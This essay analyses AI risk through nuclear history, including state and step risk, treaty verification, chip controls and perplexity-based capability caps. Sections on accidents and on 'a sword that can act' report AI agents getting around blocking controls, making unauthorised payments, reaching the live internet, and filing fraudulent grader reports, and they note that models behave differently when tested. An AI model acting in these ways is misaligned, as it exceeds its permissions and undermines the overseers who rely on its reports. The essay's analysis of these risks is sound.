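Suppose that six months of extra work would cut a system's risk from 20% to 5%. A developer with a nine-month lead can do the work and still finish first, but a developer with a three-month lead cannot. The argument is sound for the leader's own system, but if the rival finishes its system without doing the work, the combined risk is still 24%. To get it down to 5%, the leader has to stop the rival, and *Keep the Future Human* asks how exactly one side would build an AI powerful enough to do that. A gentler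 option is to give the rival the safety method. If the rival used it, the combined risk would be just under 10%.

The United States also needs a lead large enough to use. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, even though the United States was tightening its chip controls for much of that time. A gap that small leaves little time to spare. The economist Kenneth Rogoff goes further in Pearls and Irritations' *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, arguing that a permanent race to build more powerful AI is a recipe for disaster if China can eventually copy or steal every major American breakthrough. Aschenbrenner foresaw theft and wanted American laboratories to become far more secure.

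Being ahead matters for other reasons too. Unlike Oppenheimer's twenty-thousandth bomb, a better AI model has many uses, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, designing drugs and doing paid work. It may be worth having even if the rival's is nearly as good. Developers therefore have much more to lose by giving up their matches than the superpowers did. Scowcroft's point about bargaining also applies, since a government with better AI may have more to offer in exchange for restraint.

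These advantages may not last long enough to justify much danger. Asia Society notes that AI models are quickly becoming interchangeable, and that the favourite model among users of one popular programming tool changed nearly every month in 2025. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Their claim is too strong for military software, where a few months could matter in a war. But an ordinary commercial or military advantage is a poor reason to accept a risk of losing everything. Sagan's criticism applies to every lead except one that somebody uses to reduce that risk.

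### Cleaning up the gasoline

Reducing the number of matches takes a long time. Sagan favoured a freeze followed by cuts of 5 to 10% a year. At that pace, the world would have needed 28 to 57 years to go from 18,000 strategic warheads to below his threshold of 1,000. For AI, fewer matches might mean fewer frontier developers, fewer chips or a cap on what models can do. None of these looks quick either, so the condition of the room matters in the meantime.

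Sagan never explained what cleaning up the gasoline would involve. He probably did not mean missile defence, because on the same programme he said a space-based shield would not work and warned that it would lull people into thinking they could escape the problem. Kissinger said that supporters of disarmament often opposed defences because they feared making war seem bearable.

Most defences against AI disasters are easier to accept than a missile shield because they threaten nobody. They include repairing insecure software in places such as hospitals, protecting power grids, checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling medical supplies and guarding trained models against theft.

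Better defences could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose that the 2% risk in the earlier example is a 4% chance that a developer's system does something very dangerous, multiplied by a 50% chance that the rest of society fails to contain it. If better defences cut the chance of failure to 25%, each developer's risk falls to 1% and the total for five developers falls from 9.6% to 4.9%. Closing two of the five companies would reduce the total by slightly less. Defences also work against developers that nobody has identified or that refuse to sign an agreement, which makes them one of the few answers to the unilateralist's curse that do not require everyone's consent.

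Sagan's worry about being lulled still applies. If developers responded to the better defences by doubling their own risks, the total would return to 9.6%. Defences designed for failures that people can understand might also do little against a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses that nobody had foreseen or persuade someone to let it through. Progress on alignment itself is the useful way to reduce that danger.

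Gleave proposes making safety techniques so effective that they become a competitive advantage. Developers would then adopt them out of self-interest, even in countries that would never accept an inspection. Some techniques may well work this way, since customers prefer systems that follow instructions. Others will slow a developer down or make its product less capable, and someone would still have to get competitors to agree to use those.

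## Is AI risk like Kennedy's Sword of Damocles?

In Sagan's gasoline room, both enemies hold matches, but most of the people whom a nuclear war or an AI disaster would kill have no power to start one. John F. Kennedy had those people in mind when he spoke of a nuclear sword of Damocles in 1961. He took the image from a Roman story about a rather different situation.

### Who sits under the sword?

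In Cicero's version, translated in Livius' *Cicero on Damocles*, a courtier named Damocles flattered Dionysius, the tyrant of Syracuse, by saying that nobody had ever been more fortunate. Dionysius offered to let him try his life and seated him on a golden couch among silver, perfume and fine food. Then he had a sword lowered from the ceiling on a horsehair until it hung over Damocles' neck. Damocles stopped eating and begged to leave. People often take the story as a warning about power, but according to Livius its real point is that happiness is fragile.

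In his *Address to the UN General Assembly* on 25 September, Kennedy (1961) said that "every man, woman and child" lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, and that accident, miscalculation or madness could cut the thread at any moment. Unlike Damocles, these people had not asked for the seat, had no banquet to enjoy and could not leave. Kennedy therefore argued that the weapons of war "must be abolished before they abolish us".

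Kennedy gave the speech a week after Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, died in a plane crash. The Soviet Union wanted to replace the Secretary-General with a committee of three. Some people advised Kennedy to cancel the speech, according to a Kennedy Library summary reprinted by Global Sisters Report (2017). East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, and both superpowers had resumed nuclear testing in September. Kennedy told the Assembly that the United States was building up its defences over Berlin even as it proposed to disarm. He challenged the Soviet Union to a "peace race", in which countries would disarm in inspected stages, starting with a test ban, until nearly all national armed forces were abolished.

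### Accident

Kennedy assured the Assembly that American deterrent weapons were "guarded against accidental explosion or use". Eight months earlier, on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber had broken up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them completed most of the steps needed to detonate. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, concluded in 1969 that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

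The nearest equivalent in AI is a system that does something its makers neither ordered nor wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June. One agent got around the controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. These cases were far less dangerous than a falling hydrogen bomb, but OpenAI was slow to notice some of them. The four it added that week all dated from June, and it learned of three only in August or September.

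On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the live internet. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It had already paused some training in August, after its models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after that break-in had not been enough.

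Anthropic accidentally gave some of its models internet access during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Miscalculation

Kennedy used "miscalculation" mainly to mean misjudging an opponent. He had used the word with Khrushchev in Vienna that June, and Khrushchev had objected angrily. But people can also misjudge their own weapons. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert took part in the reaction. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

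OpenAI made a mistake of this second kind before the September incident. It had a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the training run was safe enough to carry out. The argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The rest of the reasoning may have been sound, but the first assumption proved false when the agent found the gap.

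Misjudging a rival is harder to document while the rivalry continues. Asia Society now puts China much closer behind the United States than it once did, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the change was Chinese progress and how much was a correction of its earlier estimate. Rendall and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a government enters a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces. They also worry about leaders who must make quick decisions from huge streams of AI-generated data.

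### Madness

No leader is known to have ordered a nuclear attack in a fit of madness, but the safeguards against such an order are weak. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The following summer, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before obeying unusual orders from the White House, although he had no clear legal power to overrule the president.

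For AI, the closest equivalent to Kennedy's "madness" is deliberate misuse, though the culprit need not be mad, since a terrorist or an extortionist may plan carefully. The bigger difference is that only a few people could have started a nuclear war in 1961, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues fear that widely available AI with the skills of a hacker or virologist would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. If one user in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a service with a billion users would have a hundred such users.

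Developers have tried to limit access to their models' most dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cyberattacks, in June 2026, and that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August for similar reasons. Such precautions help only while every developer with a comparable model takes them.

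### Does delay make the danger better or worse?

Kennedy's sword is dangerous because it keeps hanging there. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom called this kind of danger a **state risk**, which comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent in it. He distinguished it from a **step risk**, which comes from moving into a new condition and does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Step risk matters more in much of the AI debate. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) illustrates both risks with a mountaineering expedition, which faces one danger for each day it spends high up and another for each stretch it climbs.

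If nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one war in 50 years is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Abolishing the weapons after ten years would cut that chance to just under 10%. Kennedy therefore had good reason to hurry, provided disarmament was not itself too dangerous. He admitted it carried risks, but thought they were far smaller than those of an unlimited arms race.

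A superintelligence with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe when its makers switch it on is a different problem. If nothing else changes, the chance is 10% whether they switch it on this year or in 50 years. But if safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, it falls to about 3.5% after ten years. Someone who applied Kennedy's urgency here and rushed to get the dangerous period over with would lose the time to prepare.

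Nuclear technology involved both kinds of risk. *Existential Risks*, an earlier paper by Bostrom, calls the first atomic explosion the first man-made existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. Edward Teller's fear that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere ended within moments of the test, but the danger from the arsenals that followed has lasted for decades.

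However, other dangers continue while superintelligence is delayed. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that a safe superintelligence could reduce most of them, including those from synthetic biology. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with these other dangers, and to raise it if AI is comparatively safe.

In the 10% example, the best time to wait depends heavily on the size of the other dangers. The example again assumes that safety research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year, and that a successful superintelligence would end all the other dangers. If those dangers have a 0.2% chance of destroying civilisation each year, waiting about 16 years gives the best odds of survival. At 1% a year, the best wait is only one year, and at 2% it is better not to wait at all. *Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading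 guide to Bostrom's book, reports that Bostrom judged the risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself, a judgement that favours waiting.

### Which AI dangers are of which kind?

EA Forum calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, but that is true of only some of the dangers.

| Danger | Kind of risk | Effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or terrorists misuse models that are already available | State | More exposure, unless defences improve |
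| An AI system in a military command misreads a crisis | State | More exposure, unless the military removes the system |
| Rivals in a close race go to war | State | More exposure, unless governments use the time to negotiate |
| A developer loses control of a new and much stronger system | Step | No added risk from the step itself, and more time for safety research |
| A company publishes the weights of a dangerous model | Step, then state | Later exposure, which is then hard to end |

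Even loss of control is partly a state risk. In Gan's model, training a stronger system carries a step risk, while running the current one carries a state risk, because each additional month of deployment gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing down without making the next system safer therefore increases the total risk. For example, if the current system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month and moving to the next one adds 2%, the total is about 2.6% if the move takes six months and about 3.2% if it takes a year. But if researchers use the year to halve the risk from the new system, the total drops to about 2.2%.

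The answer therefore depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this. His main example takes its figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, a developer going at full speed would take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk below about 1% and to delay the developer by no more than a year, so that a rival does not catch up.

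Without any protection, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous. Safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times, which would take at least 17 of the 30 months available even if the developer devoted all its computing power to it. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could fulfil both promises. A policy that starts with safety research alone and then repeats the original development path needs somewhat higher productivity to fulfil them. At the lowest productivity for which it works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. These figures illustrate the trade-off but are not forecasts, because the inputs are guesses.

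A long series of steps can also look like a state risk. If each new model carries a 1% risk, 50 models carry the same 39% total risk as 50 years under Kennedy's sword. Releasing them half as often would halve the yearly risk but leave the total for all 50 unchanged. To lower the total, developers would have to build fewer models or make each one safer.

### The patient who is already dying

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts death from disease and ageing as a state risk that most discussions of AI leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from these causes, and a superintelligence might find cures. He therefore compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

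Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. When Bostrom assumes that the risk falls with time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

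The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the threshold at 33%. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. If future generations matter too, extinction is a much greater loss, and he notes that his 2003 work showed even very long delays could then be worthwhile. Another weakness of the surgical comparison is that a patient consents to an operation, while an AI developer would impose the risk on everyone, including people who would rather keep the 40 years they have.

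Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, because Bostrom often recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But that plan depends on an undeployed system being fairly safe, and the systems in OpenAI's cases acted on real websites while the company was still training or testing them. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers must stop before they train a dangerous system, since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. If so, the risky step is training,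 which comes before Bostrom's pause.

### A sword that can act

The sword in Kennedy's image does nothing until its thread breaks, and even the Goldsboro bomb did only what its wiring and the crash made it do. The agent that took the hospital data, by contrast, kept trying after the website had refused it, and its written reasoning repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical. Security against a capable AI system therefore has to allow for the possibility that the system will look for a way around its safeguards, which an engineer strengthening the sword's thread would not have to consider.

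Checking an AI system is harder for the same reason. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would have reason to mislead its inspectors until they could no longer correct it. On 6 October 2026 even one of OpenAI's automated graders, a model that marks the work of other models, tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

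These cases do not show that today's systems want to escape. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio's simpler explanation that earlier training rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it. But Kennedy's three causes leave out a system that gets around its restrictions because it learned in training that this works. A developer can reasonably call such a case an accident, but that doesn't mean ordinary precautions against faulty equipment will be enough.

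### Damocles had a good dinner

Cicero's story fits AI better than Kennedy's version in one respect, because it includes the banquet. People get medical advice, computer programs and much else from AI systems, and they might get far more from later ones. Nuclear weapons arguably gave people something too, since Kennedy called them a deterrent. But abolishing them would not have meant giving up a possible cure for cancer, as abandoning AI might.

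Abolition is therefore a harder choice for AI, at least if it means giving up systems that people already use. Declining to build superintelligence would require less sacrifice in the short run, because nobody would lose anything they now have. The benefits and dangers also fall on different people. Damocles could weigh the food against the sword, but someone who never uses AI may be in as much danger as its heaviest users.

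Damocles lost his appetite as soon as he saw the sword, but Rendall and colleagues argue that people who live with a danger for a long time grow complacent. Governments and the public act as if nuclear deterrence will never fail because it has not failed yet, although Rendall and colleagues consider its eventual failure a statistical near-certainty. They fear that apparent success in aligning AGI would breed the same complacency.

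Their near-certainty holds only if the yearly risk stays well above zero. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would never exceed 2%. But they are right that a clean record proves little. With a 1% risk each year, there would be a 46% chance of getting through the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb without a nuclear war. The record is decent evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, which would leave only a 2% chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

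For a step risk, quiet years are even less informative. A decade of safely running weaker AI systems would give some evidence about the danger of running them for another decade, but very little about the danger of switching on a superintelligence for the first time. Near misses are more useful because they show which precautions fail. The public could not read Jones's memo about Goldsboro until 2013, whereas OpenAI published most of its 19 cases within months. However, nobody outside the company can tell how many others it has yet to discover.

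## Which lessons of nuclear arms control carry over to AI?

Kennedy hoped to begin his "peace race" with a nuclear test ban. A partial ban came in 1963, and limits on missiles followed from 1972. These agreements fell far short of the disarmament he wanted, but governments that deeply distrusted each other signed them and mostly kept them. Many people who worry about AI would welcome agreements on AI that achieved as much.

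### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

To find out what researchers have learned from the nuclear case, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work on governing AI that drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She kept 43 works after excluding those that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing law to cover AI weapons.

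Some studies cover the early years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first failed attempts at control. Others cover strategy between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, or safety rules inside one country. The work on domestic rules is the most hopeful, and it draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations rather than weapons. Modern nuclear regulators expect an operator to show that a plant is safe. Wasil and colleagues (2024) want AI developers to meet the same requirement, which depends on neither a treaty nor a rival power.

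Hatz's central finding is that nuclear weapons and AI need not be closely similar for the comparison to be useful. The comparison supplies concepts, such as the deterrence theory that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted for MAIM, and it also supplies warnings. For example, Toby Ord's 2022 study describes how Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos. Ord therefore rejects plans to leave safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would be too close behind. Aschenbrenner's idea of using a comfortable lead to work on safety has this problem. Nuclear history also makes bold options easier to discuss, since in 1946 serious people proposed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control.

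### Are the two technologies too different?

A treaty can cap long-range missiles because they have few uses outside war, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both make a category error when they treat AI as a weapon to count and cap. On this view, they are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy.

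Other differences make a treaty harder still. A government that limits AI gives up income and perhaps medical advances, whereas scrapping missiles saves money. Private companies own most frontier AI, while governments owned the warheads they bargained over. If those companies agree among themselves to slow down, they may break competition law. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI systems are harder to verify because people can copy or alter them in a day. No AI disaster has united opinion about the danger as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

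The point about Hiroshima is weaker than it looks, because the first plan for international control failed within a year and a half of the bombing, when memories were fresh. The test ban came ten months after the Cuban crisis, in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, so a bad scare may be enough to bring about an agreement.

Hatz replies that it is useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI. This refutes the claim that the comparison is worthless, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to copy a treaty, as several of the 43 works she selected do in some form. Warnings also need more similarity than she allows, because the failure of a nuclear policy is a reason to expect an AI policy to fail only if the same cause applies. And because she selected works that draw lessons from a nuclear case, her sample probably leaves out researchers who looked at one and found nothing to learn.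 It is therefore worth asking what made each nuclear agreement work or fail, and whether AI has the same feature.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any national enrichment plant would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a version of the plan to the United Nations that June. He added that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past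 a Soviet veto in the Security Council.

In a 2021 study that Hatz summarises, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe argue that the shock of the bomb led people between 1944 and 1951 to take seriously ideas that would normally have looked naive, and that a similar shock from AI might briefly do the same. But the Baruch Plan still failed, which they blame on the growing Cold War, fears for sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy. Oppenheimer also complained about the secrecy.

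Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on fairness. They conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a scheme to preserve American dominance, and they expect rivals to see any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead the same way. The later Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, became possible in their view only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

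The lesson about fairness is plausible, but it rests on a single case, and that case has another good explanation. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms. If so, a fairer plan would have failed too. On that reading, the prospects for AI are better than they were for the bomb, because there is no public evidence of a Chinese crash programme to build superintelligence.

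### A test ban without inspectors

From 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests, which shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and by early 1963 it was asking for seven visits a year while the Soviet Union offered at most three. That summer the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and agreed on a treaty without inspections. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect an explosion with its own instruments.

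The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it hardly slowed the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after the ban than before. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in the open air the next year.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) recommend a similar approach to military AI, limiting specific, well-defined capabilities that both sides want to limit and can verify. This works best when the visible activity is also the harmful one, as with the atmospheric nuclear tests that produced fallout. The release of an AI model is easy to see, but a company can train and run one internally with little outward sign. A ban on releases would therefore push the work out of sight, as the test ban pushed nuclear testing underground. That would be a serious problem if the main concern is loss of control,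 which can happen before any release, but a minor one if it is misuse by the public.

### Counting launchers and opening factories

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of long-range missile launchers each had. Satellites could count silos and missile submarines, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. But the agreement did not limit warheads, which satellites could not count. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the total number of warheads kept rising into the 1980s.

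The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Soviet inspectors monitored a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors monitored one in Votkinsk, Russia. The Russian plant made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked very similar to that of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine to check what was inside the missile canisters.

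Hickey (2024), another of the works in Hatz's review, takes distinguishability as the lesson of the INF Treaty. An agreement becomes much easier to check if permitted and forbidden AI systems differ in a technical way that an inspector can detect. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues think that traditional arms control suits AGI badly, but one of the alternatives they propose, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications, also needs such a difference. That may be hard to find, because inspectors can identify a missile by its size, but the same AI model may find flaws in a bank's software for either the bank or a thief.

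Baker (2023) is more hopeful. He thinks that checking an AI agreement could become no harder than nuclear problems inspectors have already handled, if the checks focus on hardware and people develop the methods in advance. The X-ray machine supports his point about preparing early, since it came into use only in 1990, about two years after the treaty took effect.

Whether "no harder" is good enough depends on what a side could gain by cheating. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviets over these missiles, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if it would reveal militarily significant cheating in time to deny the other side the benefit. Huge arsenals made this standard fairly easy to meet, because a hundred hidden missiles would have changed little when each side had thousands of warheads. But if one secret AI project could bring lasting dominance, inspectors would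 have to catch every violation. If AI progress is gradual and the other side can catch up, inspections could miss as much as they did in the Cold War and still be effective.

Finding a treaty violation doesn't guarantee that it will stop. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation, and after five years of argument the United States left the treaty.

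New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, notes that the United States is now unconstrained for the first time in decades. According to a summary by CGSR (2026), an American official said that any new agreement would have to take account of China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's. Two-party treaties suited a standoff between two governments, but the AI race already involves more than two parties.

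### Chips and uranium

Baker's interest in hardware reflects a popular comparison between advanced chips and the uranium in a bomb. Developing either AI or nuclear weapons takes a large quantity of a physical input that few suppliers can make. Data and algorithms can't be controlled in the same way, as Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in a study that Hatz reviews. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap in AI.

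A supplier can use its control over chips to keep a rival behind or, with the rival's agreement, to check that neither side is cheating. These aims conflict because a country under a chip embargo has a good reason to build its own supply chain, which it might not show to inspectors.

Inspections of data centres are more likely to find large forbidden projects than small ones. Suppose a country has 200 data centres and inspectors visit 20 of them at random each year. They would have about a 66% chance of finding a project that occupies ten sites, but a 10% chance if it occupies a single site.

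The comparison with uranium also fails in several ways. Sastry and colleagues point out that chips give off no radiation, so hidden chips are harder to detect than hidden uranium. They add that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Anyone who gets the weights can skip training, the stage that needs the most chips.

An inspector can also tell what uranium is for by how enriched it is. Most power stations use fuel with less than 5% uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. But the chips used to train a dangerous AI system may be identical to those used to design a drug, and they can be reused for something else as soon as the training ends.

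The amount of uranium needed for a bomb is set by physics and hardly changes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, has for decades treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one weapon. No comparable threshold for AI computing power would last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who attributes much of the recent acceleration to more efficient use of computing power, not just more of it. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 1,200 in four years. A project that once filled ten data centres would then fit easily into one, where inspectors would probably miss it. A limit on chips can work for a while, but governments would have to keep tightening it.

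### What the proposals of 2026 would limit

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and since November he has also wanted a legal limit on how fast AI may improve AI. The table compares these proposals with the nuclear agreements.

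| Agreement or proposal | What it limits | How others could see cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Development and possession | Any dangerous plant in national hands would be a violation |
| Test ban, 1963 | Testing, a step in development | Each side's own instruments |
| Launcher freeze, 1972 | Possession | Satellites |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Possession, production and testing | Satellites and inspectors at factories |
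| Ferguson's pact among companies | Use by the public | A public release is visible to all |
| Ferguson's non-proliferation regime | Possession by other countries | Not explained |
| Altman and Brockman's capability limits | Development | Each company's own scores, with no outside checker named |
| Amodei's evaluators and speed limit | The pace of development, and the use of new models for AI research | Evaluators with an employee's access |

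None of the nuclear agreements limited the use of the weapons, because the superpowers relied on deterrence to prevent it. AI companies have no comparable way to deter a user from misusing a model, so preventing misuse has to depend more on limits on use.

### Would China negotiate from behind?

Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. In the Cold War, he writes, the Soviets were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces. But he thinks China should want to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to a pre-emptive American attack. He also thinks the United States needs a deal, because it spends more on interest than on defence and, in the war with Iran, could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz at an acceptable cost.

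Ferguson's own history suggests the opposite. The Soviet Union refused an agreement in 1946, when it was behind and vulnerable, and signed one in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. A country that is behind has more to fear from its rival, but it also has more to lose from an agreement that freezes the gap. But if Asia Society's estimate of the gap is right, China may be nearer to parity than Ferguson assumed. If the Soviet pattern holds, that would make an agreement easier to reach.

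Ferguson wants the companies to make their own binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public once criminals and hostile governments are certain to use them. A breach would be obvious on the day of the release. But the agreement would not cover what companies do with their models internally.

Ferguson's third idea is for the United States and China to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading to anyone else. Non-proliferation delayed the spread of nuclear weapons by decades, but Ferguson cites an Anthropic estimate that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. He does not say how either government would check that the other was complying.

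### A limit measured by perplexity

Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on a series of thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The thresholds could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they do not fall behind.

They suggest measuring **perplexity**, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, and if it always gives one quarter, its perplexity is 4. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, so a perplexity of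 2 is a loss of about 0.69.

OpenAI's chief scientist made the case for the measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. He published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors see where the company stood. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also proposes a first limit that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

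The scores show why he is in a hurry. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, so an improvement that used to take a year now takes about seven weeks.

As an arms control measure, perplexity has one clear advantage over counting chips, because it reflects better methods as well as more hardware. It also has serious problems, and within two weeks Anthropic's chief science officer described some of them in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a complete scheme would have to make up for the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

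Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Developers next use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results, and this teaches it much of its skill at science problems and programming. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Kaplan's figures give two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. Kaplan expects a cap on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The 1972 launcher freeze had the same weakness, because it capped launchers, which satellites could count, but left each side free to add warheads.

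In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect. But companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the slowdown might be smaller.

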